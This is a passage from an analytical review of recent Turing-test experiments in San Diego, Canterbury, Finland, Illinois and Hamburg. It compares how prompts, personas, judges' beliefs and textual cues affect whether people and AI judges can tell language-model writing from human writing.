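| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Small Llama, no persona | 93% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Small Llama, casual persona | 71% |
| San Diego | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4o, no persona | 79% |
| San Diego | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, no persona | 64% |
| San Diego | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, casual persona | 27% |
| Canterbury | 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo, formal language | 97% |
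| San Diego | 15 minutes | GPT-5, casual persona | 41% |
| Finland | 30 to 100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2, informal language | 47% (8% undecided) |

Judges' accuracy does not rise with time and is much more closely related to the model's style. Judges were right at least 64% of the time when nobody had given the model a casual style. The only casual model in the table that they usually identified was Rahimov and colleagues' Llama, which has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for the Llama that passed in San Diego.

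The length of a game is a poor measure of how much a judge sees of a witness. The Finnish participants judged one game while answering questions in another, and a judge asked about five questions on average. A judge with an hour may therefore see little more of a witness than a judge with five minutes does.

### Why the machine failed in Canterbury

The Canterbury games differed from the San Diego games that models won in at least five ways: the model, the prompt, the setting, the choice of judges and the time allowed.

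GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and Jones and Bergen mention that judges in earlier three-party tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time. However, the same researchers found in 2024 that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of two-party games, so a model of that generation could seem human to many people. The two-party game is easier for a machine, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo would have won in Canterbury with a better prompt.

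The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for formal language, and formality was one of the reasons that readers of the San Diego transcripts gave for calling a witness a machine. The prompt may therefore have made the model easier to identify. A defender of the experiment could fairly object that researchers supplied the slangy persona in San Diego, when a machine ought to find its own disguise. But a request for formal language is also an instruction about style, and it probably pushed the result in the other direction.

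As for the setting, people who have come to a laboratory may concentrate harder than people earning a few dollars at home. How much could that matter? Suppose that attentive judges would let GPT-4-Turbo win 3% of its games, as in Canterbury, and that 46% of judges guess at random, the upper limit for San Diego. Then its win rate would be:

0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 3% ≈ 25%

This is close to the 21% that GPT-4o scored in San Diego without a persona. Inattention could explain most of the gap between those two failing scores, but not GPT-4.5's 73%.

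The Canterbury group excluded experts, in line with Turing's remark in the 1952 broadcast that the jury should not be expert about machines. This should have helped the machine, so it can't explain why the judges did so well unless experts are worse than laypeople at identifying the machine. The lack of a time limit is also a weak explanation, for the reasons given above, although judges may ask different questions when they know they don't have to hurry.

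The San Diego test closest to Canterbury's is the one in which students played against GPT-4o without a persona. The students caught it in 83% of games, 14 points below Canterbury's 97%. The two groups therefore got fairly similar results with models of similar age that had no casual character to play. The opposite verdicts come from comparing GPT-4-Turbo, given a formal prompt, with a newer model given a casual one. The most plausible explanation is that the differences in model and prompt caused most of the disagreement, but because both changed at once, the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

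It would have helped if Canterbury's judges had also played against GPT-4-Turbo with the San Diego persona, and against GPT-4.5 with and without that persona. The GPT-4.5 games would now be hard to run because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

Until someone runs a comparison of that kind, GPT-4-Turbo's failure in the Turing test can't be attributed to the model alone, because the result also depended on its page of instructions and the participants in Christchurch. The model may have failed because it lacked some human trait, or only because it followed an instruction to sound formal.

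### Repair the test or retire it

Temtsin and colleagues think the problem is that the test was run too loosely. In their view, researchers who announced that language models had passed had not followed Turing's instructions, and a rigorous game gives a different result. Rahimov and colleagues also want to keep the test and make it harder. They suggest changes such as longer conversations, judges with experience of language models, and human witnesses who are experts in some field.

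Their own experiment is the best direct evidence that the test can be repaired. Judges identified the small Llama with a persona in 18 of 41 simple two-minute chats (44%) and in 22 of 31 of the stricter five-minute games (71%). Without the persona, they were right 68% of the time in the simple version and 93% in the stricter one. But the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. Every partner in the simple version was a machine, so a judge who distrusted everyone would have scored 100% without being able to tell people from machines. That couldn't happen in the stricter version, which had three parties.

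The Canterbury judges reached 97% without the quiz or the bonus that Rahimov and colleagues recommend. Those measures are sensible protection against careless online participants, but a game can evidently be demanding without them.

According to Communications of the ACM, the speakers at the Royal Society meeting, including Marcus and Hall, agreed that the test was no longer useful. The philosopher Peter Millican said that ELIZA had somewhat undermined it by showing how easy deception was. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. The computer scientist Alan Kay thought that Turing's paper should have had a fairly short half-life.

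The Canterbury result counts against the claim that people are easy to fool, because 36 of the 37 laypeople were not fooled by the machine. The men fooled them often enough, so they were not unusually hard to fool. How easily someone is fooled evidently depends on the imitator and the disguise as well as on the judge. Dillon's objection holds up better, but it concerns the test as a proof of intelligence. A researcher who wants to know how human-like a machine's conversation is can accept the objection and still find the game useful.

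Dillon also counted seven different imitation games in Turing's paper, with different people to identify and different players allowed to deceive. If that is right, an experimenter can't settle the design just by following Turing. Temtsin and colleagues' choices are defensible, especially the human imitator and the lack of a time limit, but another team could follow him just as carefully and build a different game.

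Marcus would prefer a different kind of test, which compares a machine with a person who is watching something for the first time. He estimated that it would cost $25 million to $50 million, and in 2025 he was willing to bet that no current system would come close to human performance. Rahimov and colleagues propose a similar test, the Ultimate Turing Test, which would add image recognition, speech, creative work and programming. Both proposals test ability rather than human-likeness. For example, a witness that wrote working software in ten seconds would do well on programming but would be easy to identify as a machine.

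A stricter design would therefore only partly answer the objection that judges' expectations decide the result. It can remove inattentive judges, and a human imitator shows whether deception is possible under the same conditions. But an attentive judge can still be wrong about how people write. In Rahimov and colleagues' stricter game, the persona prompt raised the Llama's win rate from 7% (2 of 29 games) to 29% (9 of 31). The numbers are small and the difference is on the edge of statistical significance, but it is in the same direction as in the San Diego study. Whether the model passes also still depends on the choice of pass mark. With the persona, it fell clearly short of 50%, but one more mistaken judge would have taken it past the 30% mark that people derive from Turing's forecast.

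Making the game stricter doesn't help identify which human traits a model lacks. Canterbury's near-unanimous verdict is more reliable than a narrow one, but it still doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo was too formal, too knowledgeable or too polite. An experimenter could learn more from the transcripts and the judges' reasons, but those could be studied after a less strict game too.

The Canterbury design makes it harder to repeat the test with fresh judges for every new model, because laboratory sessions, longer conversations and a second set of games with human imitators all take more work. The latest version of the Canterbury paper came out nearly three years after OpenAI announced GPT-4-Turbo, and its findings about that model don't carry over to the ones that have replaced it.

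## The Finnish experiment: judges who trusted colloquial language

The longest games in that comparison took place in Finland. Before collecting any data, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, and the result surprised them. Models had passed earlier tests in English, with American judges and personas that researchers wrote for the models.

Finnish looked like a harder test for language models than English. They have been trained on much less Finnish text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written standard that the Finnish available online may be a poor guide to how friends talk. Finland also has one of Europe's highest rates of AI adoption, so the judges should have been familiar with how chatbots write. In an earlier imitation game with human impostors, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it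 hard to pass as majority Finns.

The model passed anyway. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 counted as undecided.

### How the Finnish games worked

Sixty-six people registered through a participant database at Tampere University, and 36 of them completed the game remotely in May 2026. The judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together, so judges couldn't go by typing speed. After each pair of answers, the judge picked the human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote down a reason. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation.

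Unlike the San Diego judges, who explained themselves once per game, the Finnish judges gave 178 intermediate verdicts, each with a reason tied to one question and one pair of answers, so we can check which reasons went with correct verdicts.

The format comes from sociology, where researchers have long used the game to study people. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), the sociologist Harry Collins ran imitation games in the late 1980s, trying and failing to show that women were better than men at detecting men who posed as women. From 2004, Collins and Robert Evans used the game to look for "interactional expertise", the ability to talk like someone who can do something without being able to do it yourself, starting with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. In later, more refined versions of the game, judges of both sexes spotted pretenders more often than chance.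 Typed answers therefore probably contain some clues to a person's sex, even though the Canterbury judges did no better than chance.

Sociologists in this tradition think an impostor passes when their command of a group's way of talking exceeds the judges' ability to tell members from outsiders. That is why Segersven and Henttonen thought a model that passed in San Diego might fail in Finland.

### A prompt written by the model

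The researchers also had the model write the persona. They told it in a few sentences that they were organising a Turing test as part of a study of language and culture, and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model credible as the imitator. The model suggested a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who is chatting casually and is used to typing quickly on a phone. The prompt calls for short replies with incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions. It allows the model to forget details or dodge a question, and warns against lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly approval and understanding everything too perfectly.

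This is much like the character the San Diego researchers developed by testing prompts on judges. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently work out how to seem human, at least when asked to plan the disguise before the game, while GPT-4.5 apparently could not without a persona. But ChatGPT 5.2 is newer and may have learned from published accounts of earlier experiments, such as the prompt that Jones and Bergen printed in 2023.

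Segersven and Henttonen argue that model-written prompts make experiments easier to compare, since the result depends less on a researcher's skill at writing them. This is an advantage, but the model could write a different prompt if asked again, and they tested only one.

The researchers added one instruction of their own, which told the model how long the human's answer to each question was and asked for an answer of about the same length. The paper describes this target as a number of words, but the prompt gives it in characters. Without the instruction, judges might have identified the machine because it wrote more, which would have shown little about its grasp of Finnish or Finnish life.

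Deciding how much to write is part of writing like a person. If a bored participant typed four words, the model had to do the same, so it copied one human trait from the person it was competing against. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model and that they don't know by how much. They suggest comparing games in which the model is given the length of the person's answers with games in which it isn't. Until someone does, the result applies only to a model with that information, which no model would have in an ordinary chat.

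### What the pass rules out

The Finnish study scores judges with the identification ratio, a standard measure in sociological imitation games:

identification ratio = (correct − wrong) / all verdicts

It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and guessing gives 0 on average. For the final verdicts:

(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

Every judge had to choose, and the researchers reclassified three choices as undecided because the judges had given them the lowest confidence rating. The other 33 judges had at least some confidence in their choice, and nearly half of them were wrong.

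By the rule the researchers had registered, the model passed because 0.03 is not significantly different from 0. With 36 games, though, quite a few other values aren't either. The individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × 0.97 / √36 ≈ 0.32

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about −0.29 to 0.35. If each undecided verdict counts as half right, a ratio *r* corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + *r*) / 2, so the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 67%. Judges who were right 64% of the time, as San Diego's were against GPT-4.5 without a persona, could easily have produced this "pass". Judges would have needed to be right about 70% of the time to have a good chance of catching the machine under the registered rule.

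The intermediate verdicts are more informative. Judges were right in 66, wrong in 70 and undecided in 42, a ratio of −0.02. Averaged by judge, the ratio was −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.53, which gives a margin of 0.17 and a range of accuracy from about 40% to 57%. An intermediate verdict isn't quite the same as a final one, because the judge has seen less. Still, if these judges had much ability to recognise the machine, it would very likely have shown in 178 attempts.

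The result doesn't show that Finnish is as easy for a model as English. The English-language passes came from older models on other platforms, and nobody tested ChatGPT 5.2 in the same game with American judges. The researchers' expectation about Finnish may have been right for earlier models, or it may still be right and the model is now good enough to pass despite the extra difficulty.

### Colloquial Finnish as a mark of a human

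Segersven and Henttonen sorted the intermediate verdicts by the main thing the judge had gone by:

| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Selfhood, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical knowledge of what language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Situation, meaning bodily and sensory contact with the world | 14 | 0.00 |
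| Sequence, meaning consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The categories are rough. Working separately, the two researchers categorized 39% of the verdicts differently and settled those by discussion. The figure for technical knowledge also rests on few verdicts, and its advantage over the rest falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), although it is marked as significant in one of the paper's tables. The poor result for language is clearly significant (p < 0.001).

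Half of the judges also relied on language in their first verdict, and 30 of the 36 did so at least once. Those who relied on selfhood or situation at some point were less confident in their final verdicts, but relying on language was not linked to lower confidence, even though it was the cue that misled judges most.

The most common cue of this kind was *puhekieli*, colloquial or spoken Finnish. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

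In the paper's main example, a judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answered that you shouldn't stress so much about what others think, that it's okay if not everything works out straight away, and that you should do what you like even if it's a bit embarrassing. The other would have told the child to start exercising earlier, not to rush to decide what to be when they grew up, and to invest in Bitcoin immediately on turning 18.

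The judge decided that the writer of the advice about stress was human because of a missing comma and the word *mee*, a spoken form of the verb "go" where standard Finnish has *mene*. Segersven and Henttonen use the exchange to illustrate a misleading strategy, which implies that this writer was the model, though they don't say so. The prompt had told the model not to write too perfectly, and the judge took the resulting imperfections as evidence of a person.

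Because the question was about a person's life, the judge could have used the content of the answers. The advice about stress would suit almost anyone, while the advice about exercise and Bitcoin at least hints at particular regrets. Jones and Bergen had suggested in 2023 that models tend to give answers typical of people in general, without the oddities of any one person. A judge who looked for those oddities might have chosen differently, though across the experiment judging by selfhood helped only modestly.

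Without the 23 verdicts about colloquial Finnish, judges would have been right 64 times, wrong 55 times and undecided 36 times, a ratio of 0.06. The mistaken belief explains much of why verdicts based on language were less accurate than a coin toss, but not why the remaining ones were only slightly more accurate. The model must have been a good imitator in other respects too, or the judges must have been poor at finding its weaknesses.

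Judges who noticed colloquial Finnish and reached a decision picked the wrong witness 15 times out of 17. They would have been right almost every time if they had taken slang as a sign of a machine. In these exchanges, at least, the model wrote more colloquially than the people it was competing with, and this difference made it seem human. Jones and Bergen saw a similar pattern in their 2023 game. Judges who called a machine human often mentioned its slang or abbreviations, but they rarely gave that reason for calling a real person human.

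*Identity from the Outside* proposes a measure that would register this. It scores a judge's ability to tell two sources apart as |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is the absolute value of the identification ratio when no judge is undecided. A judge who is reliably wrong therefore counts as telling them apart. By this measure, the San Diego judges distinguished GPT-4.5 from humans better when it had its persona (27% accuracy, a score of 0.46) than when it didn't (64%, a score of 0.28). The Finnish model still looks nearly indistinguishable from humans, with a score of 0.03 on the final verdicts, but this is partly because judges were more often wrong when they relied on language and more often right when they relied on selfhood or technical knowledge, and the two tendencies offset each other in the overall score.

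### What judges believed a model could do

According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model benefited because the judges underestimated it. It wrote convincing colloquial Finnish, and many judges assumed that no machine could. In earlier games between people, judging by language had been the most accurate strategy, because outsiders revealed themselves by their unfamiliarity with how a group spoke. The Finnish judges used the same strategy, which may once have worked against machines too.

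The researchers call the missing knowledge AI literacy. They did not measure it, but inferred that judges lacked it from the reasons they gave. They also did not link the registration questionnaire to the game results. Of those who registered, 83% said they used language models at least once a month, so many of the judges were almost certainly familiar with them. Using a chatbot for work may even reinforce the mistaken belief, because chatbots normally reply in tidy, standard language and the user never sees what they can do with different instructions.

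In the 2023 game, people who said they knew more about language models were somewhat more accurate, but the difference was mostly between those who knew nothing and those who knew at least something. The later San Diego experiment showed no consistent benefit from such knowledge. Perhaps general familiarity doesn't help much, and judges need up-to-date knowledge of specific abilities. Researchers could test this by telling half of the judges beforehand that the model writes fluent colloquial Finnish. If Segersven and Henttonen are right, those judges should do better than the others, or at least no worse than chance when they go by language.

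Turing wanted judges without expert knowledge of machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) interprets that choice as a half-serious challenge to critics who were sure that humans were superior to other species, among which Turing jokingly included machines. Ordinary judges suit that challenge, but they are less suitable for measuring how human-like a model is, because the same model with the same prompt could pass this year and fail once everyone has heard that machines write good slang.

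Segersven and Henttonen list four things that a result depends on: the model's competence in the subject, its prompt, the signs of membership that the human participants share, and the judges' AI literacy. Their experiment held all four fixed, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is strong evidence that judges held a false belief about colloquial Finnish, but it is only a plausible guess that this belief decided the outcome, because the ratio changes little without those 23 verdicts.

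### Climbers and close friends

Insiders might be better judges, since they know things about their own group that a stranger wouldn't think to check. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, tested this in a pilot study with rock climbers and ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask anything they thought would separate a machine from a fellow climber. ChatGPT-4 passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on bodily experience. In Segersven and Henttonen's summary, it was fluent in slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

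This is roughly what one would expect from a model that was trained on a lot of writing about climbing but has never climbed. It also suggests that insiders can find a real weakness if they ask the right questions. Yet in the Finnish games, questions about bodily and sensory experience didn't help the judges, with a ratio of 0.00. The newer model may have learned to describe such experience better, or climbers may know fear on a rock face more precisely than Finns in general know any experience they all share. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, because there were only 14 such verdicts and the climbing study was a pilot.

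Being Finnish also gives a judge fairly little insider knowledge. *Who are you?*, a paper by a University of Illinois team, describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which judges had to recognise a particular person they knew. The team began with ten groups of three friends. In each round, one friend chatted as themselves, another imitated them, and the third had ten minutes to tell which was which. To stop judges from asking about a shared secret, the researchers made the players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

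The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which isn't significantly better than chance. Knowing someone well evidently didn't guarantee that a judge would recognise them in a chat about an elephant. Closeness also helps the impostor. Among the three closest groups, the judges were wrong in every round in one group and right in every round in the other two, although with three rounds per group that may be luck.

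The team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the paper's lead author. For each reply, the model received a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test, a description of the author's writing style, and the 50 most relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages the author had exchanged. The judges and human impostors were 20 friends and colleagues who had known the author for 2 to 13 years. They did not know a machine was involved, so they were judging who someone was and had no reason to look for signs of a machine. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

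As in Finland, the machine's style both helped it pass and set it apart. Of the seven judges who chose the machine over the author, five said they relied on writing style. Other participants complained that the imitation was exaggerated, with too many emojis and the same phrases in the same format. One noticed that the machine used the author's "let's gooooo" much too early in the conversation, whereas the author usually saved it for the end.

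Friends also noticed when the machine failed to react as the author would have. One had called the player incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the real author "would've pushed back". Another correctly chose the author because of a mention of New Orleans, where they had been at a bachelor party together. The machine was given the same exchange but didn't respond to it. A stranger couldn't have used either clue. The prompt may be partly to blame, since its instruction to stay on topic perhaps discouraged the model from arguing.

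The Illinois results come from one man's friends and a small number of rounds, and every judge was an insider. The Individual Turing Test, another study that *Who are you?* summarises, compared insiders with outsiders. Its judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a particular person. Current imitation methods failed with judges who knew that person but did far better with strangers. *Identity from the Outside* therefore treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different instruments. On this view, how hard it is to tell a machine from a person depends on the machine, the observer and the procedure together, so a score that leaves out the observer is incomplete.

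### The test as a probe of judges' beliefs

Defenders of the game can cite this dependence on judges as an argument for it. Jones and Bergen pointed out in 2023 that judges who invent and refine questions reveal what they think is essential to being human and hard to fake. Segersven and Henttonen go further. They want to use the game to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and which signs that community uses to recognise its own members, rather than to test intelligence. Judges' expectations would then be part of what the researcher is trying to measure.

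This is a good reply, and Segersven and Henttonen's own experiment supports it. A researcher could ask Finns what they think a machine can't do, and many might well mention colloquial speech. The game also tests whether they are right, because they have to act on that belief and the software records the result. The experiment showed that people who rely on colloquial language to recognise a human online may have a false sense of security. Segersven and Henttonen have made their platform public, so others could run the game in another language or with another group and compare the beliefs that mislead judges.

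The reply does change what a verdict is about, though. In UC San Diego's account of its research, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". That is true of human-likeness as a given group of judges perceives it at a given time, but the Finnish slang shows that it doesn't extend to measured human-likeness.

Even as a study of beliefs, the experiment gains little from the model having passed the test. The useful evidence came from asking judges for a reason after every answer and checking it against the truth. Those 23 verdicts would have revealed the same misconception even if the model had lost most of its games.

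## The Hamburg experiments: differences in the text that judges miss

A judge may fail to identify a machine because it writes so much like a person that nothing in its text distinguishes it, or because the judge overlooks or misreads a difference that is there, as many Finnish judges did with colloquial language. The machine passes either way, but it writes like a human only in the first case.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, a study led from the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a text lacks information about its source or the judge fails to use it. They call the information in the text encoding and the judge's use of it readout, two terms from research on perception. Without encoding, even the best judge can only guess, but if the problem is readout, a better judge could succeed with the same texts.

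Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the mathematics of encoding. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and an AI are to write any given text, and who always names the likelier source. This judge still makes mistakes with texts that either could have written. If humans and AI supply equal numbers of texts, the ideal judge's error rate is:

lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

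Total variation (TV) measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 1 if they have no text in common and 0 if both produce any given text equally often, in which case the judge is wrong half the time.

Real judges can't beat this limit, but they can fall far short of it. If they do better than chance over many texts, the human and machine texts must differ, but the texts may also differ when judges do no better than chance. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) concludes that even models with seven billion parameters can produce "human-indistinguishable text", because its participants rated machine-written news no differently from human-written news. Those ratings support only the narrower claim that these participants couldn't tell the two apart.

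### Paired answers to short stories

Zhao and colleagues replaced conversation with written answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand other minds. The test-taker reads a short story involving, for example, a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and explains why a character said or did something.

For GPT-4, the researchers reused answers from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which had asked 50 people and GPT-4, in its ordinary chat window, the same questions. For GPT-5, they collected new answers from people and from the model. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that no judge could identify a source by its mistakes about a character's motives, and paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story. This gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5, across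 eight stories.

Each judge read a story and then two answers, knowing that one came from a human and one from an AI. Half of the judges had to find the AI answer and half the human answer. They then rated their confidence and explained their choice in writing. The judges were 3,824 people from Prolific. Sixteen people judged each pair, four for each combination of question and answer order. Because each person judged only one pair, the verdicts are independent, unlike those in the eight-round San Diego games, but nobody could practise.

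GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, with the same instructions and 16 runs for each pair. Each model judged only pairs that contained its own answers.

### How well people told the answers apart

The study measures success by sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from any habit of favouring one response. Here the habit would be a preference for the first or the second answer. Suppose the task is to find the AI answer. A hit is a verdict of "first" when the AI answer really comes first, and a false alarm is a verdict of "first" when it comes second. Then:

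d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes about 0.674 and 25% becomes about −0.674. Judges with 75% hits and 25% false alarms therefore have a sensitivity of:

0.674 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.35

Judges who favour the first answer might have 90% hits but also 47% false alarms. Only 71.5% of their verdicts would be right, compared with 75% for the others, but their sensitivity would be practically the same, at 1.28 − (−0.08) = 1.36. They can tell the answers apart equally well and lose accuracy only because of this preference. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a negative d′ means that the judge tends to pick the wrong answer.

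For a judge with no such habit, d′ converts to an approximate percentage of correct verdicts, shown here in brackets:

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | Finding the AI answer | Finding the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

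The percentages are probably too low, especially the high ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair, from only eight verdicts per task, with a correction that keeps a perfect score from becoming infinite. The correction gives a judge who was never wrong a d′ of about 2.56, which converts to only 90%. GPT-5's real share of correct verdicts was therefore probably around 90%.

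People did much worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, though still slightly better than chance. Carelessness is an unlikely reason for the drop. The study had no ELIZA to check that people were paying attention, but people from the same website did the same task with the GPT-4 pairs and were right about three times out of four.

Finding the AI answer and finding the human answer are logically the same task, since ruling out one leaves the other. Yet people did clearly better against GPT-5 when they looked for the AI. The texts were the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from how people read them. They may have a more definite idea of how an AI writes than of how a human does. Modern three-party games usually ask which witness is human, and the Hamburg judges came closest to chance on that question.

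As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the human's or the AI's. Because GPT-4's own answers were longer than people's, this made it fairly accurate at finding the AI but worse than chance at finding the human. It also strongly favored whichever answer came first.

### What twelve features give away

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features: length, detail, typos, redundancy, punctuation, readability, variety of vocabulary, analytical tone, conversational tone, references to emotions, references to social life, and factual errors about the story. They chose these features from cues that human and AI judges had mentioned in their explanations, so an attentive reader could in principle notice any of them.

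They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights the difference between two answers on each feature and converts the sum into a probability that the human answer came first. The regression identified the human answer in 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs, getting about 2 and 9 pairs wrong respectively. GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did, but its answers were still easy to distinguish from theirs.

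Schnell's formula turns these figures into a minimum distance between the sources. For pairs, the two things to tell apart are "human answer first" and "human answer second". If someone can do this with an error of 7.5%, the lowest possible error is no higher than that, and so TV is at least:

1 − 2 × 0.075 = 0.85

For GPT-4 the minimum is about 0.97. Both figures depend on the assumption that the regression would do as well on new pairs from the same sources. Even so, they are far from the near-zero separation that people's verdicts on GPT-5 might suggest.

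The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the regression learned its weights from pairs labelled "human" and "AI", while each person saw a single unlabelled pair. Without labelled examples, a person can't know that punctuation matters more than length. The regression's success shows only that the texts contained information that could be used to tell them apart.

People probably did worse against GPT-5 both because the texts had become more alike and because they read them less well. The regression's errors more than quadrupled, so the task did become harder. An unbiased judge with the regression's accuracy would have a d′ of about 4.2 for GPT-4 and 2.9 for GPT-5, a drop of roughly a third. People's d′ fell by 43% when they looked for the AI and by 75% when they looked for the human. The comparison is rough, since the GPT-4 figure is based on about two errors and is therefore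 very uncertain, but it suggests that people also made poorer use of the differences that remained.

### Length, a cue that stopped working

GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were long. They also had fewer typos and more repetition than people's answers. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed mostly in their denser punctuation and lack of typos.

To find out what judges went by, Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression again, this time to predict the judges' choices instead of the true source. Its weights show how strongly judges took each feature as a sign of a human or an AI. The researchers then compared the two sets of weights:

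alignment = (**e** · **r**) / (|**e**| × |**r**|)

Here **e** lists the encoding weights, which show how the features differ between the sources, and **r** lists the readout weights, which show how judges used those features. The result is 1 if the judges weighted the features in the right proportions and −1 if they had every feature backwards.

Suppose, as an invented example with two features, that length is unrelated to whether an AI wrote a text and that dense punctuation is a sign that one did, so **e** = (0, −1). Judges who treat both greater length and denser punctuation as signs of an AI, but give length twice the weight, have **r** = (−1, −0.5). Their alignment is 0.5 / 1.12 ≈ 0.45, because they are right about punctuation but rely mostly on length, which is irrelevant.

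People's alignment was 0.78 when they looked for GPT-4's answer and 0.70 when they looked for the human one. With GPT-5, these figures fell to 0.62 and 0.35. People still gave substantial weight to length, although it no longer differed between AI and human answers, and they made little use of punctuation and typos. GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.92 in both tasks. It treated dense punctuation and redundancy as signs of an AI, and typos as signs of a human.

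Zhao and colleagues suspect that people had learned to expect long answers from earlier chatbots and hadn't updated that expectation. Results from judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week offer some support. When looking for GPT-5's answer, these judges didn't put misplaced weight on length, made better use of punctuation and typos, and were more accurate. But chatbot use made no difference to accuracy when people looked for the human answer, or in either task against GPT-4. Different people judged the two models, so the study didn't track whether anyone's habits went out of date.

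Other studies disagree about how much experience helps. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI writing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one, even though some articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise their origin. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, however, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found no link between how often people used AI and how accurately they judged. Their passages were only about 100 words long, and Russell and colleagues pooled the votes of five people, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

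Feedback did help in Prague. There, 254 native Czech speakers each compared 17 pairs of passages that continued the same text, one by the original author and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. The group without feedback seems to have expected an AI to sound static and formal, and to have assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. Their odds of being right were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read, compared with about three times higher in the group with feedback.

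Participants who got no feedback until the end were also least accurate when they were most certain, and fewer than half of those verdicts were right. A few were consistently wrong, apparently because they followed a rule that led them to the wrong answer and had no reason to drop it. Feedback largely fixed this, which is direct evidence that these judges were limited by a failure to use differences present in the text. But 65% accuracy with feedback is still modest, and nobody knows how far it would rise with more than 17 pairs.

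Readers also relied on misleading cues when judging text from earlier models. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that readers took words about family and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author, although both were equally common in human and AI self-descriptions. An AI that used more of such cues could therefore seem more human than people do.

### GPT-5 as a judge

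GPT-5 did far better than people when given the same pairs and instructions, with no labelled examples or feedback. This is stronger evidence than the regression's success that people miss differences present in the text, because GPT-5 worked under much the same conditions as they did.

It is less clear why GPT-5 did so well. Since it judged only its own answers, it may have recognised its own writing. Research on that ability is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one study in which models showed some ability to pick out their own text, and another in which they chose the answer they considered best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that they consistently failed. GPT-5 could also have done well without recognising its own writing, by noticing the dense punctuation and the lack of typos, and its choices are consistent with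 that.

The difference between the two judges' results could come from the judges, the texts, or both. Zhao and colleagues could have checked which by having GPT-5 judge GPT-4's answers and GPT-4 judge GPT-5's.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave many AI judges the same 557 pairs of conversations from San Diego's three-party games and asked them to pick out the human witness in each pair. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.1 was right 68% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. None of these judges was among the witnesses, so newer models seem to be better at the task even when the text isn't their own. Some of their advantage may come from training data that included output from the older models they were judging.

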